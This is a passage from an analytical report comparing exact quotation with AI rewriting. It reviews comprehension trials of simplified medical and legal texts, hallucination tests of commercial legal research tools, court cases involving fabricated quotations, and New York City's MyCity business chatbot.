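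The experiment is good evidence about which answers people like and how long they take to check them, but a deployer also needs to know what people understand. The perceived utility ratings don't measure that, because nobody asked the raters what the answers meant. They don't measure correctness either, since the raters often lacked the knowledge to judge it. The models are also long outdated.

### A comprehension test with 4,563 readers

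Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues (2025), all at Google, tested comprehension directly in *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*. They had the model Gemini 1.5 Flash simplify 31 difficult texts while keeping as much of the information as possible. They randomly assigned 4,563 adults to read the original, the simplified version or both, and excluded people with a background in the subject. Each text came with two multiple-choice questions, written by researchers who had not seen the simplified versions.

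Readers of the originals answered 44.3% of the questions correctly and readers of the simplified texts 48.2%, a gain of 3.9 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 6.3). The gain was about the same when people could not look back at the text. It differed greatly by subject:

| Subject | Gain in correct answers (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Medical research articles | 14.6 |
| Finance, such as tax and employment | 5.5 |
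| Aerospace and computing news | 3.8 |
| Law, such as leases and contracts | 3.5 |

Readers tended to gain most on questions that few people could answer from the original, many of which were about the medical articles. The largest gain, 38 points, was on a question about a lung disease. The original described "emphysematous destruction of lung parenchyma". The simplified text called this damage to the lung tissue from emphysema and added that emphysema is a disease of the air sacs. That explanation probably helped most, but it was not in the original passage, so a deployer who allowed only paraphrase would have had to forbid it.

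The same rewrite contained a wording error. The original called the disease "increasingly recognized", meaning that doctors identify it more often, but the simplified text said it was "becoming more common". The question was about what happens to the lungs, so the error did not lower anyone's score.

The gain in law was small, perhaps because legal texts are harder to simplify. A medical term often has a plain equivalent, but a lease can be difficult because of its conditions and exceptions, which remain even when the words are simple. Guidroz and colleagues did not test this explanation. Their readers also had no personal reason to understand the texts and may have rushed to collect their payment. A tenant reading their own lease would probably try harder, which could increase or reduce the benefit of simplification.

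### Hospital letters that patients can read

In *Generative Artificial Intelligence to Transform Inpatient Discharge Summaries to Patient-Friendly Language*, Zaretsky, Kim and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 rewrite 50 real discharge summaries from New York University's hospitals. A discharge summary is a record of a hospital stay for the patient's next doctor, but American patients can also read it online.

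| | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 1,520 | 338 |
| School grade needed to read it, by formula | 11.0 | 6.2 |
| Understandability score | 13% | 81% |

The understandability score comes from a checklist of features such as clear layout and organisation. Two doctors on the research team filled it in, and no patient took a comprehension test.

Another 25 doctors compared the rewrites with the originals, with two doctors reviewing each rewrite. In 54 of the 100 reviews they rated the rewrite completely correct, and in 18 they saw a possible risk to safety. Of the 46 reviews that found some inaccuracy, 24 identified omissions, only 4 identified hallucinations, and 18 identified errors that were harder to classify. In one rewrite, a patient had received "water pills for heart problems", which sounds like treatment for a new crisis, although the patient was only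 resuming their usual medicine.

The figure of 54 is uncertain. The two reviewers of a summary agreed only 48% of the time on whether it deserved the top rating, about as often as if each had given that rating at random in 54% of cases (0.54² + 0.46² ≈ 0.50). The omissions are less surprising, since the rewrites were less than a quarter as long as the originals. Zaretsky and colleagues thought omissions less dangerous than hallucinations because patients could still look at the original, but a patient who needs a rewrite is unlikely to find the missing detail there.

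A later study of 20 heart patients' summaries, *Evaluation of a large language model to simplify discharge summaries*, suggests that rewriting a document one segment at a time preserves more of its content. Experts agreed that GPT-4o's version was complete in 92% of ratings when it worked this way, compared with 78% when it rewrote the whole document at once. Ratings for correctness were slightly lower with the segmented method, at 80% instead of 85%.

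### Why a reading grade can mislead

The school grades in the New York study come from the Flesch-Kincaid formula:

Grade = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59

The formula measures length, not meaning. *From Structured Records to Patient Narratives* (2026) gives the example of "ptosis", a short word for a drooping eyelid. "She has ptosis" (three words, four syllables) gets a grade of 1.3, while "She has a drooping eyelid" (five words, seven syllables) gets 2.9, so the explanation is rated harder to read than the jargon.

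Studies that measured both readability and comprehension show that text can score better on readability without being better understood. Guo, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?*, had 150 people read summaries of medical research. The language model's summaries had better readability scores than those written by people, and readers rated the two about equally, but they answered significantly more questions correctly after reading the human-written summaries. The summaries that the model was asked to make simple got the lowest ratings for simplicity.

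A rewrite may also be hard to read. *Can "AI" Be a Doctor?* (2026) found that GPT-5, without special instructions, answered one set of patients' questions at a grade level of 17.6, or university level. In *From Structured Records to Patient Narratives*, instructions that kept a summary closer to the medical record raised its grade level. If readers also find such summaries harder to understand, rewriting will improve their understanding less when a deployer uses these instructions to reduce wording errors.

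### Two trials from 2026 with very different gains

The best-designed comparison of 2026 found only a small benefit from simplifying text. Alarifi, Luo and colleagues randomly gave 803 people either a radiologist's report on a brain scan or a version simplified by ChatGPT 5.2 (*Psychological Impact of AI-Simplified Brain MRI Reports*, 2026). On a 7-point quiz, people who read the original averaged 5.61 and those who read the simplified version averaged 5.78. The difference was statistically significant on the paper's rank-based test, but a rough 95% interval for the difference in averages runs from −0.02 to 0.36. Anxiety was the same in both groups.

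Readers of the original already scored 80%, which left little room for improvement. Participants answered questions about somebody else's scan, and more than 80% of them had a university degree. Patients with less education might have gained more.

*Comprehension of an artificial intelligence-generated discharge letter versus a traditional discharge letter* (Bert, Rosset and colleagues, 2026), a study from Turin, found a much larger effect. GPT-4 rewrote a fictional Italian-language letter in simpler language, with clearer organisation and more explanations. Among 341 adults, the median comprehension score was 2 out of 5 with the original and 4 with the rewrite. Among 791 medical and nursing students, who read a different version, the median was 3 out of 6 with the original and 4 with the rewrite. Two of the researchers, both doctors, found no invented content in the rewrites.

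Bert and colleagues assigned letters by whether a person's age was odd or even. This isn't true randomisation, though there is no obvious reason why odd ages should go with better comprehension. A bigger problem is that about a quarter of the adults did not finish the quiz. The rewrite group's advantage would have disappeared if everyone missing from that group had scored 0 and everyone missing from the other group had scored 5, but such scores are very unlikely.

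After adjustment for education and other differences, the rewrite added 1.67 points for people without experience in healthcare and 0.46 points for people who had worked or studied in it. The worked example assumed that rewriting would make no difference for professionals, so it slightly overstated the case for quotation, at least for this letter.

The rewrite made no significant difference in either group to one item, the date of the follow-up appointment, which was already plain in the original. The letters' scores on an Italian readability formula barely changed, so the gain probably came from better organisation and explanations.

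*Impact of GPT-4–Generated Discharge Letters on Patients' Medical Comprehension* (Holderried, Sonanini and colleagues, 2026) also compared standard letters with patient versions. According to the news report *AI Patient Letters Improve Discharge Understanding*, the gains were largest for concrete instructions. Readers could still fully report only 29.9% of the key points about preventing complications with the patient version, compared with 26.7% with the standard letter. Readers seem to need more than simpler words when they have to apply advice to their own lives.

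### Survey interviewers who were not allowed to explain

Government statisticians faced a similar problem long before language models. In *standardised interviewing*, interviewers read every survey question exactly as written and must not explain it in their own words, to avoid influencing the answers. Critics argued that people may understand the same words differently.

Schober and Conrad (1997), in *Does Conversational Interviewing Reduce Survey Measurement Error*, tested the rule in a laboratory. Professional telephone interviewers asked questions from three large government surveys. One group kept to the standardised method, and the other could clarify what the questions meant. Respondents answered from fictional descriptions of a household's circumstances, so the researchers knew the right answer to each question.

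Both methods were almost perfectly accurate when the description clearly matched the words of the question. When the match was unclear, clarification increased accuracy by almost 60%. Conrad and Schober, in *Conversational Interviewing and Data Quality*, give the example of someone who has bought a lamp and is asked whether they bought furniture. Someone who bought a table can answer without help, but the lamp buyer needs to know how the survey defines furniture, and rereading the question doesn't tell them.

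Exact wording therefore did no harm when it answered the question, but it failed when the person needed a definition it did not contain. A patient with only one kidney who reads "If you have kidney disease, take only 1 tablet a day" has the same problem as the lamp buyer if they don't know whether having one kidney counts as kidney disease.

Clarification helped both when people asked for it and when interviewers offered it unprompted. Unprompted clarification matters for a chatbot because someone who wrongly assumes that a lamp isn't furniture has no reason to ask. However, clarification made the interviews much longer.

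Letting interviewers explain questions could also make answers depend on who asks them. West, Conrad and colleagues (2018) tested this in a national face-to-face survey, reported in *Can Conversational Interviewing Improve Survey Response Quality without Increasing Interviewer Effects?* Clarification improved the answers without substantially or frequently increasing the differences between interviewers. Interviewers didn't always follow the strict rule either. Conrad and Schober (2000) reported that those at one organisation departed from it 20% of the time on average.

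The experiment supports explaining approved text more than rewriting it. An interviewer can read the approved question and then explain what the survey means by "furniture". An extractive system could do the same by quoting an approved definition after the question, if somebody had written one. It would still have to recognise when a user's case is doubtful, which requires a conversation, and trained interviewers may be better at this than a chatbot.

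### Does clear writing make errors more believable?

People may accept a mistake more readily when it is easy to read, which psychologists call the *easiness effect*. Lisa Scharrer and colleagues at the University of Münster studied it in *When science becomes too easy*. They found that people trusted their own judgement more and felt less need to consult an expert after reading science articles written for the public than after reading articles written for experts, according to Times Higher Education's *Public more likely to ignore experts if science is too easy*. *Simplified science communication via videos tempt people to overestimate their ability* (Schissler, 2025) describes a similar result for videos.

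Suppose, as an invented example, that 40% of readers check a difficult text with a doctor, who catches any error, but only 20% check an easy one. Then 60% of the errors in the difficult text get through, compared with 80% in the easy text, which is a third more. The Stanford timings also suggest that more errors would get through in reworded text, because readers who do check a reworded sentence have to work harder.

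In the study by Guidroz and colleagues, simplification also made readers more confident, by 0.24 on a scale from −2 to 2. It increased confidence significantly in law, for example, where only 3.5% more of the answers were correct. Some of the extra confidence was deserved, but the researchers concluded that confidence is a poor measure of comprehension.

Other results weaken the objection. In *Indicators of trustworthiness in lay-friendly research summaries*, Jonas, Kerwer and colleagues gave 1,467 lay readers short summaries that varied in how easy and how scientific they sounded. A scientific style affected trust more than easiness did. In *Enhancing Patient Understanding of Perianal Fistula MRI Findings Using ChatGPT*, 31 patients who did not know which text came from the AI rated its summary of a simple scan report as much more readable than the original but about equally trustworthy.

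In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, Shekar and colleagues had 300 people judge medical answers. The participants rated AI answers that doctors had classed as inaccurate very similarly to real doctors' answers. This shows that lay readers are poor at spotting errors, but it doesn't show that clear writing caused the similar ratings, because the answers differed in more than clarity.

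Clear writing can also help readers notice a mistake. One hallucination in the New York summaries was that a patient had come to hospital because of chest pain. A patient who never had chest pain would probably notice this in plain English, but could not have noticed a wrong laboratory value in either version. The objection is therefore most serious for facts that readers cannot check against their own experience, such as doses, deadlines and test results.

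### Writing the approved text plainly in advance

If readers trust plain text more, somebody should check it before they see it. A deployer can have a person or a model rewrite its guideline, policy or leaflet once, have an expert approve the plain version, and have the system quote that version. Readers then get the easier wording, and the expert has a chance to correct a change such as "becoming more common".

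Guo and colleagues' study supports this approach, since people understood human-written plain summaries better than the model's. Newer evidence is less favourable to prepared text. In *ReLay* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026), 50 people read three expert-written plain summaries of medical reviews. For three other reviews, they first questioned a chatbot based on GPT-5.2 and then read a summary written to suit them. They understood more with the personal summaries.

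Practice may explain some of the improvement, because everyone read the expert-written summaries first. They also had a conversation about the research before reading the personal version, and that may have taught them something, as a conversation did the lamp buyer. Tests of several models and methods in the same study showed that personalisation could also add hallucinations and reinforce a reader's existing biases.

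Tools can help organisations write plainly. The Sydney Health Literacy Lab's *Trial Evaluation* describes a randomised trial with 211 people who write health information. Those who used an online editor produced texts that, according to readability scores, required fewer years of schooling. Because these scores are weak measures, the deployer should still test the texts on readers, as the European rules for medicine leaflets suggest. A language model can't replace those readers. *Large Language Models' Simulation of Patient Comprehension of Discharge Summaries* found that four models overestimated how easily people find information in hospital summaries.

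Advance approval doesn't work for text that differs for every person. One leaflet can serve a million patients, but each discharge summary describes a single hospital stay, so somebody would have to check every rewrite. Many hospitals hope to avoid that work.

### Measured gains in the break-even condition

The first section showed that, if both methods select content equally well, quoting succeeds more often than rewriting when u(quote) / u(rewrite) > w(rewrite). Here u is the chance that the reader understands the text, and w is the chance that the rewrite contains no wording error. The trials provide the ratio u(quote) / u(rewrite).

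| Trial | Original | Rewrite | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidroz and colleagues, all subjects | 44.3% | 48.2% | 0.92 |
| Alarifi and colleagues, brain scan | 5.61 of 7 | 5.78 of 7 | 0.97 |
| Bert and colleagues, adults (medians) | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0.50 |
| Bert and colleagues, students (medians) | 3 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 0.75 |

The hospital studies suggested a w of roughly 0.94 to 0.98 for answers to medical questions. At those values, rewriting is much better for the Turin letter and slightly better for the mixed texts. For the brain scan, the result depends on the exact error rate.

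For single subjects, Guidroz and colleagues give the gains as percentage points, which still set a limit on the ratio. If a share r of readers understands the rewrite and the gain is g, the ratio is

(r − g) / r = 1 − g / r

This ratio is highest when r = 1. For medical articles, it can't exceed 1 − 0.146 ≈ 0.85, so rewriting is better unless more than about 15% of the rewrites contain an error. The limit is about 0.95 for finance and 0.97 for law. If r was close to the overall 48.2%, the finance and law ratios were about 0.89 and 0.93, so rewriting is still slightly better. But the range for w comes from medical questions, and a model may make more mistakes when rewriting a lease.

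These ratios somewhat understate how well rewriting does. Guidroz and colleagues based their questions on the original texts, so a rewrite that changed a tested fact would have lowered its readers' scores. The 48.2% already reflects such errors, and multiplying by w counts them twice. But the test had only two questions per text, so w still matters for the rest of each text.

Both sides of the condition must also be measured in the same unit. In *Large language model–based simplification of breast imaging reports*, a study from November 2026, doctors judged 10.5% of the simplified reports potentially misleading. Per report, w is 0.895, below the brain scan's ratio of 0.97, so quotation would be better. If each misleading report had one wrong point out of seven, w per point would be 1 − 0.105 / 7 = 0.985, above 0.97, so rewriting would be better. The per-report calculation is right if a single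 mistake can spoil the whole report, as a mistake about a suspected tumour would.

Whether quoting or rewriting is better also depends on how much harm a wording error does compared with a misunderstanding. Per 1,000 questions, rewriting produced about 146 more correct answers for medical articles and 35 more for legal texts. If 2–6% of rewrites contain a wording error, 1,000 rewrites would include 20 to 60 errors. In medicine, a wording error would then have to do 2.4 to 7.3 times as much harm as a misunderstanding, depending on the error rate, before quoting became the better choice. In law, 0.6 to 1.8 times as much would be enough, and a tenant who misses a deadline because of a wording error may well lose more than one who is confused and asks somebody.

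All of these ratios come from originals that were hard for the public to read. Guo and colleagues found that where people had already written a plain version, readers understood it better than the model's. The ratio is then above 1. Since w can't exceed 1, quoting is better even if the model makes no wording errors.

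## Legal research tools: invented quotations and selective ones

Simplifying legal texts raised readers' scores by only 3.5 percentage points in the test by Guidroz and colleagues. Lawyers probably gain even less from a rewrite, and they risk more, because courts decide what a statute requires by interpreting its exact words. Under an American law on compensating victims of crime, for example, an offender owes less once the victim gets back "any part of the property". In *Robers v. United States* (2014), banks had made loans on fraudulent applications and then taken over the houses that secured the loans. The Supreme Court decided that "the property" meant the money the banks had lost, not the houses. A paraphrase such as "anything of value that the victim recovers" would have suggested the opposite result.

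Judgments need even more care, because only part of a judgment is law. The *holding* is the court's ruling on the legal question it had to decide, and it binds lower courts in the same jurisdiction. The rest may recount the facts, repeat a party's argument, describe a lower court's reasoning or give a dissenting judge's view. A later court can also overrule the holding. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) therefore proposes judging each legal claim by whether its source supports it for the relevant jurisdiction, date, court and stage of the proceedings, and even an exact quotation can fail on any of these points.

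### The Stanford test of commercial tools

Most American lawyers look up statutes and judgments through LexisNexis or Thomson Reuters' Westlaw. Both companies added generative tools in late 2023, and LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford and Yale tested such promises in *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), which a law journal published in 2025.

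The researchers prepared 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so they could not choose questions after seeing which ones the tools got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, 70 depended on the place or date, 22 contained a false premise, and 30 asked for simple facts, such as who had written an opinion. Between March and May 2024, they pasted each question into three products and graded the answers by hand. Another grader, who had not seen these grades, agreed with them on 85.4% of a sample of 48 answers.

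An answer counted as a hallucination if it had either of these faults:

- **A false statement.** For example, the answer denies that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage.
- **A true statement with the wrong source.** The answer correctly states that the Constitution protects same-sex marriage, but cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. Magesh and colleagues call such an answer *misgrounded*.

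A lawyer who copies a misgrounded answer into a brief gives the court a source that doesn't support the argument. The LexisNexis slogan was true only in that the links led to real documents. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, it cited a real case in which someone else wrote the opinion.

Answers that gave no sources, or that refused the question, counted as incomplete. The last column of the table leaves these out.

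| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

Ask Practical Law AI looks as safe as Lexis+ AI in the fourth column only because it so often failed to give a complete answer. Westlaw's rate is high partly because its answers were longer, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI. If Lexis+ AI had written 350 words with the same error rate per word, about 26% of its answers would have contained a hallucination (1 − 0.83^(350/219)), which is still below Westlaw's 33%.

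Exact quotation would have prevented some of these errors. Westlaw's tool wrote that the court in *Bragg v. Linden Research* had recognised players' intellectual property rights in what they created in the online game *Second Life*. The sentence in the judgment begins "Linden announced that it would recognize", so a quotation would have shown that the company, not the court, made this promise. In *Chizmar v. Mackie*, however, the tool reported a trial court ruling that the Alaska Supreme Court had reversed. Quoting the passage describing that ruling word for word could have misled a lawyer just as badly.

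Magesh and colleagues also classified the likely causes of the hallucinations, which gives a rough idea of how much quotation could help. Reasoning errors, such as misreading a relevant passage, contributed to 61% of Westlaw's hallucinations and 28% of those from Lexis+ AI. If quotation had prevented all of these, the hallucination rates would have been:

- Westlaw: 33% × (1 − 0.61) ≈ 13%
- Lexis+ AI: 17% × (1 − 0.28) ≈ 12%

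Even by this optimistic estimate, about one answer in eight contains an error. The remaining errors came mainly from retrieving the wrong documents or relying on legal authority that did not apply, and quoting the text does not correct either problem.

The researchers chose difficult questions, so the rates do not measure how often the tools fail in everyday work. LexisNexis also released a new version soon after the test.

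### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Newer tests have mostly covered other products. For Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), lawyers and law librarians graded answers to 200 research questions from American law firms without knowing who or what had written each answer. Three specialist tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) scored 78–81% for accuracy, and ChatGPT with web search scored 80%. The specialist tools scored six points higher than ChatGPT on average for the quality of their sources. Overall, the four products scored 74–78%, compared with 69% for lawyers who worked without generative AI.

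These accuracy scores include partial credit, so a score of 80% does not mean that one answer in five was wrong, and the scores cannot be compared with the Stanford rates. The selection of products may also make the industry look better than it is, because vendors could withdraw before publication. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reported that at least one major vendor took part and then did not want its results made public.

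*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) counts unsupported claims in eight experimental RAG systems. The 317 questions concerned the European Union's data protection law (GDPR) and Luxembourg's civil code. The table gives the share of answers with at least one unsupported claim for two systems that used GPT-5 and differed only in how they searched for passages.

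| Search method | GDPR | Civil code |
|---|---|---|
| By keywords | 20.1% | 8.3% |
| By similarity of meaning | 36.2% | 22.0% |

The worst of the eight systems, which used a small Llama model, reached 48.3% on the GDPR. Changing the search method alone nearly doubled GPT-5's rate there and more than doubled it on the civil code, so a law firm can't predict how a product will perform from a test of its language model. With keyword search, only 1.5% of GPT-5's individual claims about the GDPR lacked support, but its answers contained about 18 claims each, so one answer in five included an unsupported claim.

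A legal tool also has to recognise when the right authority is missing. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, showed models a passage from a judgment that cited another case, and asked which of several holdings the passage was citing. The right holding was removed from 1,670 of the 5,314 items, so the correct answer to those was "none of these". Six language models still picked a holding in 38–86% of them. An extractive system with the same weakness would display an exact quotation from the wrong case.

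Demir also tested four *decision models*, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious one picked a wrong holding in 30% of the items that had no right answer. But it abstained on 26% of the items that did have one, while each language model did so on fewer than 8%. Most of the language models were small, cheap ones that Demir ran with little reasoning, so the strongest current models may do better.

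None of these tests includes Lexis+ AI or Westlaw's tool, so they don't show how much those products have improved since 2024. Errors from such tools still reach the courts. In *United States v. Farris* (April 2026), a lawyer admitted using Westlaw's CoCounsel, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data. The appeals court wrote that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers".

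### Real cases with invented quotations

The best-known failure is inventing cases. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers cited at least six judgments that ChatGPT had made up. An invented quotation from a real case is harder to notice, because anyone who looks up the case will find that it exists.

In May 2026, a judge found seven problems with quotations in a single brief, according to *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). The quotations either did not appear in the cited rulings or misrepresented them. After a law clerk caught fabricated quotations in the first draft, the lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge fined him $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course.

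Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, describes a failed correction in the Delaware case *Leiske v. Kidd*. In January 2026, the defendants told the court that the plaintiffs' brief contained fabricated quotations. The next day, the plaintiffs' lawyer, who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, admitted that he had revised the brief with a generative tool and not verified the citations. He filed a new version without the quotation marks, but it still described the cases wrongly. The court issued its opinion on sanctions in November.

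A string check would have flagged the first Delaware brief and passed the second, which no longer contained the false quotations. If a firm checks only the text between quotation marks, a writer can pass by deleting the marks. An extractive system prevents this because it displays only quotations.

Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. Robert (2026) reported in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher, had identified 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. The database has separate labels for fabricated authorities, false quotations and misrepresented authorities, and one case can have all three. The entry for *Mata* lists ten fabrications, one false quotation and seven misrepresentations.

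The published summaries do not give a current total for false quotations alone, but they do show how the categories overlap:

- **Invented cases or citations** occurred in 91% of 342 American entries up to October 2025, according to Burton, in *AI Hallucinations Dominate as the Key Challenge in Legal Cases*, a personal data project. At most 9% of those entries, or about 31, can have involved only false quotations or other faults.
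- **Real authorities cited for something they do not support** occurred in 933 of 2,203 matters (42%) by October 2026, as Demir reports.

Some entries involve only a false quotation. In *LaRoche v. Sterett* (November 2025), a lawyer misquoted one real case. Vermont's Supreme Court ordered its decision filed in all the lawyer's pending cases in the state's trial courts.

New cases have fallen from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin told Robert that better models and tools were largely responsible. But the database includes only errors that a court noticed, and an invented case is much easier to notice than a subtly wrong quotation from a real one. Invented cases could therefore be disappearing faster than other errors.

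### What a string check would catch

Lawyers may alter quotations if they mark the changes. In "[T]he parties' dispute over arbitrability specifically falls within those carve-outs", the brackets show that the writer changed a small letter to a capital. A string check for legal texts has to allow for brackets and ellipses, for example by ignoring capitalization inside brackets and checking the words on each side of an ellipsis separately. However, such a check will also accept a quotation that leaves out the word "not" and marks the gap with an ellipsis, which can reverse the meaning.

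| Error | Would a string check catch it? |
|---|---|
| Invented case | Yes, because there is no text to match |
| Invented or altered quotation from a real case | Yes |
| Exact quotation with the wrong page number | Only if the stored text includes page numbers |
| False description without quotation marks | No |
| Exact quotation that omits a qualification | No |
| Exact quotation from an overruled case or a dissent | No |

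Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, planted such errors in excerpts from real briefs to test whether AI could find them. A GPT-5 system with access to legal databases found 95.2% of the quotations in which the researchers had replaced one or two words with synonyms. It found 83.2% of the misrepresented holdings but only 52.8% of the wrong page numbers. Just 40.8% of its warnings pointed to a planted error, although a few of the others identified real mistakes by the original lawyers.

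Plain string matching would be better at detecting swapped words, but it needs the text of the judgment. The test included 132 correct citations that a look-up in CourtListener, a free database, could not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as hallucinated, and GPT-5 flagged 25%. Because only some of the missing cases are invented, a tool that cannot find a case should report "not found" and leave the user to look elsewhere.

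### Precision Specialty Metals and the missing sentence

*Precision Specialty Metals v. United States*, a case from long before these tools existed, shows how a quotation can pass every check of its wording and still mislead. The Court of International Trade refused to give the government more time and ordered it to file a response "forthwith". Mikki Graves Walser, the government's Justice Department lawyer, filed it twelve days later, and the court rejected it as late. She asked the court to reconsider, arguing that she had met the order, and quoted earlier opinions on the meaning of "forthwith".

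One quotation came from an appeals court opinion that defined "forthwith" as immediately, or as soon as reasonable effort allows. Walser's twelve days might just fit that definition. But she left out the next sentence, which gave the Supreme Court's view that in court procedure "forthwith" usually means within 24 hours, a twelfth of the time she had taken. Her second quotation came from a Supreme Court justice's dissent, and she left out its reference to the same 24-hour ruling.

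The trial court reprimanded her because the brief "omitted directly relevant language from what was represented as precedential authority", according to the legal database vLex. The Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit upheld the reprimand in 2003. Judge Friedman wrote for the court that she had misquoted, and failed to quote fully from, two judicial opinions.

The first quotation would have passed a string check. It would also have passed the stricter rule suggested for the hospital systems, which accepts only whole sentences, because Walser cut the text between two sentences. Displaying the whole paragraph would have shown the judge the 24-hour rule.

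A lawyer may cut a quotation like this to win a case, but software could make the same cut just by matching text to a question. The first sentence defines "forthwith", so it closely matches a question about the word's meaning, while the second looks like only a reference to another case. A lawyer could also steer the system by asking for authority that twelve days is soon enough, much as the wording of a search steered Google's snippets about coffee and blood pressure.

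### Overruled cases, dissents and distant definitions

Showing users a full paragraph would not have protected them from every error in the Stanford test. Lexis+ AI described a rule from the California case *Arturo D.* as if it were still in force. The rule allowed police to search a car for a driver's identity papers. The tool cited *People v. Lopez* in support, although *Lopez* overruled *Arturo D.* Lawyers avoid such mistakes with a *citator*, a service that records how later courts have treated each case.

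A legal research tool has to check the cases named inside a quotation as well as the case it quotes. In another answer about abortion law, Lexis+ AI cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds* with a positive citator symbol, because no court had overturned it. But the answer relied on that judgment's description of *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software was suppressing citations to overruled cases, which would leave the lawyer with the bad rule and no way to trace it.

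Dissents are a problem because they appear in the same document as the holding and often state a rule more forcefully. A sentence beginning "The statute plainly requires" could come from the majority or from a dissenting judge. A party's argument or a lower court's reversed ruling can look equally authoritative when quoted alone.

Statutes cause a different difficulty because they often define a word in one section and use it in many others. Suppose a shop asks whether it may send advertising to customers who left a pre-ticked box ticked. Article 6 of the GDPR allows a company to process personal data if the person has given consent, which could sound like permission if quoted alone. But Article 4 defines consent as requiring a clear affirmative action, and leaving a box ticked is not one. Like the lamp buyer in the survey experiment, the shop needs the definition as well as the rule.

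| Problem | What the tool should display beside the quotation | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted qualification | The full paragraph, with a mark wherever words are missing | The qualification may be pages away |
| Overruled authority | The date, the citator's verdict on the quoted point, and the status of any case named in the quotation | The citator may be out of date or cover only the case as a whole |
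| Dissent, party's argument or reversed ruling | Who is speaking, the type of opinion, and how the court decided the point | Software can usually read the type of opinion from a heading, but a party's argument may have no label |
| Definition in another section | The definition, with the part of the law to which it applies | The word may have no definition in the statute, only in later judgments |

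Publishers can prepare much of this in advance, like the recorded links between lines of a medicine leaflet. Definitions are the easiest, because statutes often collect them in one section and software can attach each one wherever the defined word occurs. Labelling the speaker of every sentence in millions of judgments would take far more work. A language model could add those labels, but it might attach the wrong label to an exact quotation.

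### Legal information and legal advice

A lawyer can read the paragraph, check the citator and decide whether the quotation helps, but many people who consult AI about the law have no lawyer. By Vaquill's count in October 2026, 885 of the 1,492 American entries in Charlotin's database involved people who represented themselves.

Services for these people usually offer *legal information*, which explains the law in general terms. *Legal advice* applies the law to one person's situation and recommends what to do. U.S. states generally reserve legal advice for licensed lawyers but allow court clerks, libraries and websites to give information. The line between the two is vague and differs from state to state.

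Suppose a tenancy law reads as follows (the text is invented):

> A tenant may contest a notice to leave within 14 days of receiving it. If the notice came by post, the period is 17 days.

A tenant writes that a notice arrived by post on 1 March and asks what to do. The service could quote both sentences, which would be giving information. It could also answer, "You have until 18 March, and you should contest the notice now." This looks much more like advice, because it calculates a deadline for one person and recommends an action.

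The difference between legal information and legal advice gives public services, such as New York City's chatbot for business owners, a reason to quote. A quotation describes the law for everyone and leaves readers to apply it to their own situation. But raters in the test by Worledge and colleagues rated answers more useful when they drew conclusions, and people with legal questions often most want the conclusion that turns information into advice.

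Even when a service only quotes, choosing what to quote can involve judgement. If the service displays only the sentence about post, it has decided which rule applies to this tenant. That choice is probably helpful, but it would be wrong if a neighbour had put the notice through the door. Displaying both sentences leaves the decision to the tenant.

People without legal training also ask questions that contain mistakes. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) warns that a model may accept a user's mistaken legal premise and build its answer on it. Magesh and colleagues found that Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's tool often corrected false premises, but Das and colleagues found that questions containing them were particularly likely to produce unsupported claims. They also found that citizens' questions generally produced more unsupported claims than legal experts' did.

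An extractive system adds no false claims, but it doesn't point out the user's mistake either. A tenant who asks how to use "my 30 days to contest the notice" would receive the sentence about 14 days and might not see the difference. The service could display an approved line above the quotation, such as "Check the time limit below, because it may be shorter than you think", and add a free advice centre's telephone number. Neither addition applies the law to the tenant's case, and together they make a missed deadline less likely.

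## Government chatbots limited to official pages

A public service that wants to give legal information without giving legal advice could quote its own pages. Several governments have chosen a looser rule that lets a language model write the chatbot's answers, but only from official pages. This controls which pages the model can use, but the search step can still pick the wrong page, the model can reword it badly, and the page itself may be wrong.

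### MyCity's illegal advice

New York City opened a chatbot for business owners on its MyCity website in October 2023, promising information from more than 2,000 city web pages. In March 2024 The Markup, a nonprofit newsroom, reported that owners would break the law if they followed some of the chatbot's advice.

| Question | Chatbot's answer | The law |
|---|---|---|
| Can I take a cut of my workers' tips? | Yes | State law forbids it |
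| Do landlords have to accept housing vouchers? | No | City law forbids most landlords to reject tenants for using them |
| Can my shop refuse cash? | Yes | City law has required most shops to take cash since 2020 |

Ten Markup staff members separately asked about vouchers, and all ten got the wrong answer. Asking again would therefore not have exposed the mistake.

The answers alone don't show which step failed. The city's pages may not have covered the point, the search may have missed the right page, or the model may have misread it. Joren and colleagues found that models often answer even when the retrieved passages are insufficient. A chatbot that does this is not meaningfully limited to official pages.

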